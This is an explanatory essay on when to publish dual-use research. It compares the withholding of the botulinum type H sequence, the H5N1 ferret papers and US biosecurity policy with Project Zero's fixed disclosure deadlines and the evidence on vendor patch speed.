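# When to publish dangerous research: disclosure timing in biosecurity, computer security and language model release

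## What a decision about disclosure timing involves

Disclosure timing is the choice of when each part of a research result reaches each audience. For most research the choice is easy, and researchers publish when the work is ready. It becomes hard when a result would also help someone do serious harm, as with a paper on a new toxin or a way into a hospital's computers. Biologists, computer security researchers and developers of artificial intelligence have all had such results and have settled on different practices.

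Disclosure timing becomes a question once a result exists and its finder must decide what to do with it, even if the decision is to keep it private. In CERT/CC's *Why this guide*, which introduces a handbook from an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, the finder repeatedly asks what to do with the information and whom else to tell, and stops when the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Whether to do dangerous research at all is a separate question, which governments sometimes decide. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), for example, bars federal funding for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society.

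### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as a front door latch that gives way when someone pushes a bank card into the gap. An *exploit* is a working way of using the weakness. For the door, this is the card and the knack of sliding it, and for software it is usually a piece of code. Someone can know about a vulnerability without having an exploit for it, and much disclosure policy depends on that difference.

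A *patch* is a change that removes a weakness and that its maker can easily copy to everyone affected, such as the update a phone installs overnight. A new door latch is not a patch in this sense, because a locksmith has to repeat the work at every door. Willis (2025), who writes for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, points out that a flaw remains open for a user until that user installs the fix. The time between a fix's release and its installation is usually called the *patch gap*.

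An *embargo* is a period in which a few people know a result and the public does not. For example, newspapers may receive a report the evening before its release and promise to print nothing until morning. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, describes two ways an embargo can fail. Someone may leak the result, which becomes more likely as more people join the embargo, or an attacker may find the same flaw without a leak. The second is a case of *rediscovery*, in which someone else finds or rebuilds the result independently.

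*Dual-use research* is done for good ends, but its results could also help someone do serious harm. For example, a study of which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed could help someone write a warning label or make the gas. Taken loosely, the term covers nearly all research, since someone could misuse almost any fact. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies only to information that someone could misuse with little or no modification, and whose misuse would threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale.

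In machine learning, programs learn from examples. A trained model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers it learned during training. The next-word suggestions on a phone keyboard can come from a small set of weights stored on the phone. Training a large model can take a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights takes little of either, so nobody can recall them once a developer has published them.

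### Parts and audiences

Suppose a laboratory builds a program that can copy a person's voice from a short recording. Its result has at least four parts: the warning that such copying now works and that fraudsters could use it; the method, which the researchers would normally describe in a paper; the code and training data; and the trained model, which someone with no knowledge of the method might be able to run. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) divide the result more finely and treat content, timing and distribution as separate choices. They consider "release" or "don't release" a false choice, and think that arguing in those terms has helped to polarise the debate.

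The parts of a release help different people. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that a strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that had not quite reached it. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford the training. If the voice laboratory publishes its paper but keeps the weights, it therefore hinders a small-time fraudster but does very little to stop a well-funded intelligence service.

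Whether a warning can go out at once depends on how much it gives away. Project Zero now announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, and holds the technical details for later. The 3 November 2026 update of the team's live list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, included a flaw in Samsung's image-processing software. It gave the date of the report (28 October) and the date the deadline expires (26 January 2027), but nothing that would help anyone find the flaw. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". This argument is good for software because every attacker already assumes that a complex program has flaws. It applies less well to the cloned voice, because a criminal who had never considered imitating a company director on the telephone learns from the warning that it works. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an *attention hazard*, and recognise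 that the publicity that gives fraudsters the idea may also push telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake.

Different audiences also need different amounts of detail. The maker of a faulty product may need every detail, while its customers need to know only that they should update. Other researchers want enough detail to check the work. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe several arrangements between secrecy and full publication, including case-by-case requests, prior approval for material at a given level of danger, and informal circles of researchers who trust one another. Information shared this way can still spread further than intended. An expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted observed that information is very hard to control once a government has it, even if the government received it on a need-to-know basis.

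The order of these steps matters because the laboratory can publish next year the code that it withholds today, but it cannot withdraw code that thousands of people have copied. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the *access ratchet*. On its own, it is a reason to release little at first and add more later. But delay hinders defenders and honest researchers as well as attackers.

### Ways of timing a release

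Some biologists wait for an *event*, usually the arrival of a countermeasure (anything that prevents or reduces the harm). In 2013, researchers and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery of a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, as CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin* recounts. The journal planned to add the sequence once an antitoxin existed, according to the health reporter Helen Branswell. Such a wait has no fixed end, and if the countermeasure never arrives, the details stay unpublished.

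Security researchers often set a date for publication in advance. They report a flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) and set a deadline, 90 days in Project Zero's case, after which they publish even if no patch is ready. The deadline is meant to hurry the vendor, so this approach depends on there being a vendor who can fix the flaw.

*Staged release* means publishing versions of increasing capability at intervals, as OpenAI did in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. The delay lets the developer study how people use and misuse a weaker version before releasing a stronger one. This requires a result that comes in weaker and stronger versions, so it can work for language models but not for a genetic sequence.

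These rules can be combined. A developer might move from one stage to the next on fixed dates or only after some outside event. That event can be bad news, such as another group publishing the same thing, after which continued secrecy protects very little. Ovadya and Whittlestone also describe periodic evaluation, in which researchers withhold a result and reconsider at intervals, such as every two months, based on how much defences have improved.

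Two alternatives don't make everyone wait. One is to publish at once, which has long been normal in machine learning. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) describes a "zero notification paradigm" in which researchers who study attacks on learning systems tend to publish without first warning the people who build or use those systems. The other is *vetted access*, which means giving the sensitive part of a result only to people or organisations that someone has checked. Because vetted access is mainly a choice of audience, it can be combined with any of the timing rules. A laboratory could give its voice model to approved researchers this month and to the public when some condition is met, or never.

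### What it means to have no patch

Delaying publication until there is a countermeasure, or until a deadline meant to force one, makes most sense when somebody can produce the countermeasure. Software suits this approach well. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that it then spreads over the internet, in many cases automatically. When the flaw is in a website, every visitor is protected from it as soon as the owner fixes the site.

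They contrast this with a 2019 fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking, not a fault in the telephone, and no company can remove that habit with an update. The habit is also useful, so people would lose something if they stopped trusting voices, whereas they lose nothing when a programming error is fixed. Changing the habit would require a very large number of people to behave differently.

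"No patch" here means that no single simple, copyable change removes the harm, so any defence will be partial or slow. A detector that recognises artificial speech might help, for instance, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that running one could require monitoring people's calls, using a lot of computing power and tolerating some false alarms about ordinary conversations. A company that sells voice cloning can also build in obstacles. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention Lyrebird, which made users speak particular phrases so that they could not simply feed in a recording of someone else. This protects people from Lyrebird's customers, but not from a fraudster who has obtained another model's weights and runs them at home.

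Many harms are therefore partly patchable, and it helps to ask which part. A bank that accepts a customer's voice as a password, for example, can stop doing so, and that one decision protects all its customers from fraudsters who would use a cloned voice to get into their accounts. But a fraudster can still use the cloned voice to phone a customer's grandmother and ask for money. Her defence is advice, such as to hang up and call back on a known number, and advice spreads slowly and unevenly. A researcher who delays publication until banks have changed their systems is waiting for a fix that can be completed, but one who waits until grandmothers are safe may never publish.

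### Where the positions divide

People who disagree about timing often agree that the result is dangerous. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace part of the dispute to differing beliefs about whether restriction works. Sceptics expect another group to build and release the technology anyway if the motive is strong enough. Others reply that even a delay can help substantially if defenders use the time to prepare.

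Whether to delay publication depends on two questions. The first is whether anyone can make a defence and get it to the people at risk, because a delay helps only if someone can use the time. The second is how soon others will have the result anyway, because that limits how long a delay can be useful. A competent software vendor can usually fix a flaw and distribute the patch, and the risk of rediscovery is then a reason to keep the embargo short. A long wait is easier to defend for a toxin that has no antitoxin yet but could have one, if few laboratories could find the sequence for themselves. A voice-cloning model is a harder case on both counts. The defences against it are piecemeal, and a rival laboratory may be only months behind, so a delay might achieve little. But immediate release would give a working tool to people who could never have built one.

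## Withholding details until a countermeasure exists: the biosecurity position

When a discovery could help someone kill a great many people and no treatment exists, some biologists would announce it but withhold the details until one does. An attacker who has released a toxin or a contagious virus cannot recall it, and an antitoxin or vaccine that nobody has begun to develop may take years to reach hospitals. Compared with those dangers, keeping a few pages of genetic data out of a journal for a year or two seems a small loss.

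These biologists would publish a warning about a danger at once and delay only the instructions for producing it, because doctors and drug developers cannot prepare for a danger they have never heard of. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, defended this approach in a 2013 editorial, according to *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Relman thought that publishing some results in full could help people who mean harm, while classifying them as secret could shut out the scientists who would develop the defence. Leaving out a few details would give those scientists time, though only temporarily, because the data will get out eventually. He also cautioned that research as a whole suffers if scientists withhold results casually or often.

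Doubt about the size of a danger is usually a further reason to wait. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. Hostile groups do read the literature. Atanda and colleagues recount that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical publications. No large-scale attack followed, so the episode is better evidence of intent than of what a reader can do with a paper. Warnings can also create an attention hazard by drawing hostile groups to a danger. Lewis and colleagues trace al-Qaeda's interest to public American worry about bioterrorism, and defenders of waiting have to accept some risk of the same effect.

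### Botulinum type H

The best-known use of the rule involves botulinum toxin, a paralysing bacterial product and the most poisonous substance known. By 2013 scientists knew seven types, A to G, and had an antitoxin for each. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to release the toxin in Tokyo in the 1990s (WGBH, 2013).

Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health found what looked like an eighth type of botulinum toxin in a sample from a baby with botulism. None of the existing antitoxins seemed to work against it. They called it type H, and in October 2013 they and their colleagues described it in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*. The papers left out the gene sequence, which a skilled person could use to produce the toxin. The journal normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, but its editors agreed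 to the authors' request for an exception until an antitoxin existed. Neither Relman nor David Hooper, the journal's deputy editor, could name an earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons.

Even people who took the danger seriously disagreed about what to do with the papers. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, pointed out in Scientific American's *Botulism Bioterror Worries Keep Research under Wraps* that the authors could have withheld everything until the antitoxin was ready. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported in *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) that one of the journal's own reviewers had given similar advice. The reviewer thought the paper would be of little use to medicine or biodefence without the sequence, and suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing it in full. Hooper answered that the finding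 was too important to delay. Gilberto Chavez, an official at the California department, told Branswell that an antitoxin would require work by many partners and suggested that even partial publication would speed up that work.

That answer assumed that the partners would get the sequence, or at least the bacterium, but for a long time they got neither. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the strain in 2011, and in May 2012 officials from health, defence and law enforcement agencies met Arnon and asked again. They wanted to test whether the antitoxin in the national stockpile would work. In September Michael Kurilla, a biodefence official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote that if the talks still made no progress he would "simply declare defeat". The CDC received the strain in January 2014, three months after the papers came out.

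Scientists outside the government had no more success, according to NPR. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for even part of the sequence, which would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients. Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin could not get the material either, although he had studied these toxins for 30 years and his laboratory already worked under federal rules for dangerous microbes. Johnson (2014), in *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H*, argued that the California team's own results pointed to a hybrid of types A and F. Johnson told NPR that with the sequence, his laboratory could have made the toxin and studied it definitively.

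There was also confusion about who had decided on secrecy. One laboratory and one journal had made the decision, but the journal's editors had told readers that US government agencies approved publication without the sequence. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, corrected them on behalf of the Department of Health and Human Services, stating that officials had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding anything. The California department withdrew its own statement that federal agencies had asked for secrecy. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that could be misused, was not involved.

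Within a year of receiving the strain, the CDC found that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. In NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), Robert Tauxe of the CDC explained that the part of the toxin that does the damage acts like type F, but the part the immune system recognises is very similar to type A. In December 2014 scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence. In June 2015 researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that an existing antitoxin blocked the toxin in mice and in nerve cells. Susan Maslanka, the study's first author, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, and guessed that it had weakened by the time they used it.

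Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University and a former chair of the advisory board, reviewed the affair in a commentary published with the 2015 study. He praised the California researchers for spotting the danger themselves, and the journal for spreading the warning without the recipe. He also approved of eventually sharing the strain only with researchers vetted by the federal government, but thought other laboratories could have had it sooner, perhaps before the papers appeared. He objected to the complete withholding of the sequence, which the California researchers could have shared in confidence under the kind of agreement laboratories use to exchange materials. Other scientists had to work it out again. Keim suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that a *sunset clause* could require its eventual release, so that nobody could use secrecy to hold off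 competitors.

The California department replied that it did not usually identify matters of national security. It said it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat, and had since handed control of the strain to the federal government. The lack of an immediate threat is a fair reason not to rush to publish a sequence, but it does not explain why the CDC had to wait more than two years for a sample.

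Lewis and colleagues treat type H as a case in which secrecy backfired, because it left so few groups able to work on a treatment or check whether the danger was real. Much of that damage came from withholding the material even from people the government already trusted with dangerous microbes, and the waiting rule does not require such withholding. If the journal had published the sequence in October 2013, Johnson could have settled the question sooner, but so could anyone else with the same skills have obtained it. A confidential copy would have served Johnson just as well. The California team was also lucky to be wrong. Because an antitoxin already existed, secrecy delayed only the discovery of that fact. If the team had been right about type H, the same delay would have held up work on a needed treatment.

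### The H5N1 influenza papers

Two years before the type H papers, the advisory board had itself tried to separate the warning in a piece of research from the instructions for repeating it. The research was on H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely passes between people but often kills those who catch it. Lewis and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) figures of 454 deaths among 860 laboratory-confirmed cases since 2003. In 2011 Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin separately altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as a model for people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

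In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general finding but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board considered the finding valuable on its own because nobody had previously been certain that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. The journals delayed publishing the papers. Early in 2012 a group of influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, paused similar experiments to leave time for discussion, and the pause lasted about a year.

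The plan needed a way to get the withheld details to people who had a use for them, such as health officials who watch for dangerous changes in viruses circulating among birds. *Science* and *Nature* made such a system a condition of leaving anything out. But experts convened by the WHO in February concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

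US rules were a further obstacle. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) traces the difficulty to a 1985 presidential directive, under which the results of basic research are either open to everyone or classified. Classification was impractical here because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export controls, which govern sending sensitive technology abroad, generally do not cover published findings, but a detail sent privately to a laboratory in another country may count as an export. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) reports that the board learned in March 2012 that redaction would trigger export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible. That left it to choose between publishing the papers and not publishing them.

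The board met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could improve surveillance of the virus. They also feared that withholding the details would damage the international cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse. They doubted that the benefits would come soon, because surveillance at the time was poorly equipped to detect a highly contagious strain before it spread. One of them, Michael Osterholm, alleged in a leaked letter that officials had picked the speakers to get the board to reverse its position. He added that Fouchier already had another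 result that was not in the manuscript, and that the board had therefore only put off the problem.

Collins (2012) announced in April, in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. The journals published the papers in May and June. Neither Collins nor the board cited a new vaccine or drug as a reason for publication. The majority had come to consider the papers less dangerous and more useful, but the option the board first preferred was also unavailable when it voted. Both the majority and the dissenters still wanted a way to give sensitive details to people with a legitimate need for them.

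The type H authors and their journal later used redaction anyway. In *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research* (2013), Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues, including Relman, Keim and Osterholm, welcomed this as the step the board had originally recommended for H5N1. They also noted that they knew of no formal review by the export control departments. Redaction may therefore have worked for type H partly because nobody tested it against the rules that had blocked it for H5N1. Few have tried it since. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) lists disputes over the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In each, editors and advisers eventually favoured publication.

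### From communication plans to the 2026 policy

On paper, US policy had long offered options besides publishing in full or not at all. In 2007 the advisory board proposed a framework in which researchers with a worrying result would plan how to communicate it, and could change its content, timing or distribution. A team with a new toxin might publish the symptoms now and withhold the sequence until an antitoxin exists, while sharing it with laboratories trying to make one. The type H team changed the content and timing but neglected the distribution.

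Later policies required planning for some federally funded work. The 2012 policy covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, and called for assessing the risks and benefits and planning how to reduce the risks. Imperiale and Casadevall complained that it gave no guidance on how to quantify the risks or benefits. The government extended these duties to research institutions in 2014, issued guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017 and combined the rules in a single policy in 2024. Communication plans remained part of this approach. Journals still had to judge papers for themselves, and Arturo Casadevall, who edited one, told NPR in 2014 that editors were handling such papers ad hoc and lacked the expertise.

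Atanda and colleagues, who wrote their framework at the research organisation RAND, give an example of what a plan might contain. A team scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences, each from 1 to 5, and repeats the assessment before publication. A study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences can go ahead, but the team publishes its results without the methods or the sensitive data.

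In July 2026 the US government replaced the 2024 policy with one that bars federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The new policy deals mainly with which research may happen and only briefly with publication. Scientists who want federal money for work that might fall under the ban must help write a risk mitigation plan. The safeguards the policy lists for these plans include telling journal publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letters, they must describe the precautions they took, any limits on information that came with their funding, and the status of their institution's review. The policy encourages but does not require journals to set up their own review procedures. It has no rule on when to release withheld details.

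Guidance from individual agencies could fill some of these gaps. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and gave the institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review bodies. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, promised guidance within the 120 days but contained no publication rules. The notice kept projects that might count as dangerous on hold until NIH had set its requirements.

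The new policy would almost certainly have barred federal funding for the H5N1 experiments, because its list of dangerous outcomes includes making an agent spread more easily and changing which hosts it can infect. The policy does not seem to cover the discovery of type H, which came from a sick baby and which nobody had made more dangerous, so the researchers and their journal would again have to decide for themselves whether to withhold details. The ban exempts the development of countermeasures, but the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that its broad categories would impede work on infectious disease threats. If ASM is right, some treatments could arrive later, and details withheld until those treatments exist may have to wait longer too.

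The policy treats purely computational research more lightly. It does not prohibit anyone from building models or software that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. Its restrictions begin when someone proposes to make or modify the agent itself. A team could apparently publish a program that designs toxins without taking any of the steps described above, although the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor such work. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, published in August 2026, proposes a more detailed system, with criteria for when to redact or delay particular methods, and with secure platforms that give users different levels of access.

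### When the wait has no end

A scientist who withholds a result because they believe no countermeasure exists can be wrong. Type H was a false alarm, and botulinum toxin X seems to have been another. Researchers identified toxin X in 2017 by searching genetic data with a computer, and it also raised fears of a toxin with no countermeasure. Gregg, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) reported their result in the title of their paper, *Botulinum neurotoxin X lacks potency in mice and in human neurons*.

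The next alarm could be real even though two were false, and a needless wait may do less harm than a needless release. But this justifies waiting only if people can still check the claim in the meantime. Lewis and colleagues recommend caution under uncertainty, but they also conclude that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. For type H, getting that information took little more than sending the strain to the CDC. Anyone who withholds a result on these grounds should, from the start, give an independent laboratory the means to test it.

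Withholding details until a defence exists can also delay the defence indefinitely, if developing it depends on those details. The type H sequence was dangerous because someone could use it to make the toxin, but a laboratory developing an antitoxin could use it the same way. With H5N1, the board's majority thought the details would improve surveillance, which was part of the defence. Sometimes alarm over a published result leads to work on a defence. In 2001 Australian researchers published a result on mousepox that raised fears of a smallpox virus able to escape the vaccine. According to Lewis and colleagues, some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. A warning without the method might have had the same effect.

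It may also be unclear when a countermeasure is good enough to end the wait. A laboratory can test whether an antitoxin neutralises a toxin, but an influenza vaccine may work well against one strain and poorly against the next. A vaccine against all strains was still a research goal when Imperiale and Casadevall wrote in 2015. If the journals had waited for a complete defence against H5N1, they would have waited years.

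Withheld details are hard to keep secret for that long. Arnon warned the journal's editors that anyone could request the type H sequence under California's public records law. He also feared hackers, so his team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. Such precautions make withheld data harder to preserve, and Casadevall and colleagues had asked how anyone would preserve it for later generations of scientists.

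Keim's sunset clause would set an end date, which the type H plan lacked. Hooper had said in 2013 that nobody could tell when an antitoxin would be ready. The clause would stop a discoverer from withholding data indefinitely, whether out of caution or to stay ahead of rivals. (Leonard Smith, an army scientist and a friend of Arnon's, told NPR that Arnon had acted from conviction.) But if the date arrived before the antitoxin, the data would become public while people still had no defence. It would be safer to require the discoverer to share the data with vetted laboratories after, say, a few months. Public release would still depend on the countermeasure, with a review at set intervals in case none was ever developed.

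A deadline would also do less to speed up the countermeasure than it does in computer security, because type H came from nature and had no manufacturer responsible for developing an antitoxin.

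## Publishing on a fixed date after warning the vendor: the computer security position

Researchers who find a flaw in software usually warn the vendor privately and publish the details later. The industry calls this *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, and its members disagree about who should choose the publication date. Some think the vendor should, because publishing before a patch exists exposes users to attack. Others think the researcher should, by setting a firm deadline like Project Zero's 90 days. (Project Zero uses the term only for the first arrangement, but CERT/CC and Anthropic, which both set deadlines, use it for the second as well.)

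For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors choose when flaws would be published. Project Zero (2019) recounts that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Vendors can easily put off a fix because customers do not complain about a flaw they have never heard of, and a company's programmers always have other work. A publication date that the vendor cannot move gives its managers a reason to put the fix first.

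Google (2015) argued that attackers invest considerably more than defenders in finding flaws, so the most skilled attackers often already know about a flaw that a researcher finds in a popular product. This makes a slow fix more harmful, because these attackers can use the flaw during the embargo, while the people at risk cannot take even simple precautions such as turning off the affected feature.

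Publishing an unpatched flaw informs other attackers, but Project Zero considers the added danger small. Breaking into a modern device often requires several flaws used in sequence, and a typical report describes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could usually have found a substitute for the published flaw. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The team therefore accepts a few unpatched disclosures in return for faster fixes in all the other cases. This argument depends on attacks requiring a lot of skilled work, so it weakens as AI does more of that work.

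### One report from warning to publication

On 27 February 2026, Google Project Zero reported a flaw in Apple's system libraries, which contain code that many programs share. The dates come from the team's public log, and the steps come from its rules at the time.

The team sends the vendor a detailed technical description and a notice that the report will become public after 90 days if no fix is available. Within about a week, the team also lists the report in its public log. Apple's 90-day deadline was 28 May.

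The vendor then has to confirm the problem, write a fix, test it and send it to users. Project Zero's researchers often suggest a fix. They also offer to check the vendor's fix, because first attempts have sometimes been incomplete or introduced another flaw. Apple released its fix on 11 May, 73 days after the report. Under Project Zero's rule, the details were due for publication 30 days later, on 10 June, which gave users time to install the update.

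If Apple had expected to finish the patch up to 14 days after the 90-day deadline, it could have asked for a grace period. If it had missed the deadline without one, Project Zero would have published the flaw on day 90 with no patch available. If Apple had declined to fix the flaw, Project Zero would have published it immediately, treating it as an ordinary bug that needs no secrecy. If the team had found that someone was already using the flaw against real users, Apple would have had seven days instead of 90.

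Some vendors never answer. CERT/CC, the American coordination centre that contacts vendors on behalf of researchers, describes its procedure for these cases in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. It tries to alert *downstream vendors*, the companies that build the silent vendor's code into their own products, then sends the silent vendor a reminder and publishes.

### How the deadline reached 90 days

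In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It allowed exceptions, such as for flaws that attackers were already using and flaws that could be fixed only by changing an established technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline.

Other organisations chose longer periods. By 2015 Yahoo allowed 90 days and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, allowed 120. Google described its own 90-day deadline as a middle course.

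Early that year, Google published details of a Microsoft flaw after reportedly refusing to wait two more days for the patch, according to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*. In February, Google introduced the 14-day grace period and began moving deadlines that fell on weekends or American public holidays to the next working day.

Users also need time to install a patch, and Project Zero has tried two ways of providing it. In 2020 it published every flaw on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it on day 20. The policy was meant to encourage vendors to finish patches sooner so that users had longer to install them. Willis (2021) reported that vendors had not become noticeably faster, and that they still worried about details being published before most users had updated. The team therefore changed to "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to write the patch and users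 30 more to install it. Willis expected to shorten both periods gradually, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the team kept 90+30 until November 2026.

The practice of announcing new reports within a week began in 2025 and addresses a delay that occurs before users can install a fix. If a company that makes a graphics chip fixes the software that runs it, the owner of a phone with that chip remains at risk until the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in an update. Willis calls this the *upstream patch gap*. The manufacturer learns from an early announcement that a fix is coming and that it should ask the chip company for it.

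### Whether deadlines make vendors faster

The main academic evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, and compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

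The study did not randomly assign flaws to be published or kept private, so its result depends on how well the statistics adjust for differences between the two groups. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalysed the study's data, which include 2,081 patches and cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch the public flaws. The post's explanation is that finders tended to keep the most serious flaws private and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it estimated that patches for private flaws took about 35% longer on average. The difference was around 90% for mild flaws and 13% for severe ones.

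These estimates deserve little weight. The post says that its model fits the data poorly, and the direction of the estimates also seems wrong. In this kind of model a positive coefficient normally means that patches come sooner, so under the post's definition of the variable, the printed results would mean that vendors patched private flaws faster. The post may simply describe the variable incorrectly, but the reanalysis is more useful as a warning about the raw comparison than as a second measurement.

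The findings of Arora and colleagues, even if correct, cover only what vendors do once a flaw is public. A deadline is meant to make vendors act before then, through the threat of publication. Most of the evidence on whether that threat works comes from Project Zero, which has an interest in making its policy look good but publishes its figures.

Google's first figures, in 2015, showed that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 flaws within 90 days. For the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since the previous October, the share was 95%. The second figure overstates how quickly vendors acted, because it excludes flaws that were still unfixed, such as any reported in November and still open in February. The longer record is more convincing, because by July 2025 the team had published only 95 reports without a patch, out of 2,131 with a 90-day deadline that were either fixed or still open.

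Schoen (2022) examined 376 reports from 2019 to 2021 in more detail. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021, and vendors missed both the deadline and the grace period only once in 2021. The averages varied widely between vendors:

| Vendor | Fixed reports, 2019–2021 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 |
| Google | 56 | 44 |
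| Apple | 84 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 83 |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 |

Schoen cautioned that the numbers are small and that the trend may partly reflect changes in which products the researchers chose to study. Vendors may also treat Project Zero's reports as urgent because they know the team will publish. This makes the figures a poor guide to how quickly the industry fixes flaws in general, but it is the effect a deadline is meant to have.

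The figures lack a comparison group of vendors that received similar reports without a deadline. The nearest substitute is the team's experience of slow fixes before it used deadlines, and two examples it gives of later improvement. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Together with the study by Arora and colleagues, this evidence makes it likely that deadlines speed up patches.

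The right length for a deadline is much less clear, since none of this evidence compares 90 days with, say, 45. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a theoretical paper, models the choice of a protected period for the vendor and notes that its length affects how good the patch is as well as how soon it arrives. A vendor in a hurry may release a fix that doesn't fully work.

### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

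On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced a simpler and stricter policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls it "Full X", meaning that the team publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team has dropped the grace period and the 30 days for installing a patch.

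Silvanovich's main reason is that language models help people find flaws faster and make it more likely that several people will find the same one. After a patch comes out, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what flaw the changes fixed, and write an attack on people who have not yet updated. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, but language models have also made it so quick that Silvanovich considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that attacks can begin as soon as the patch appears.

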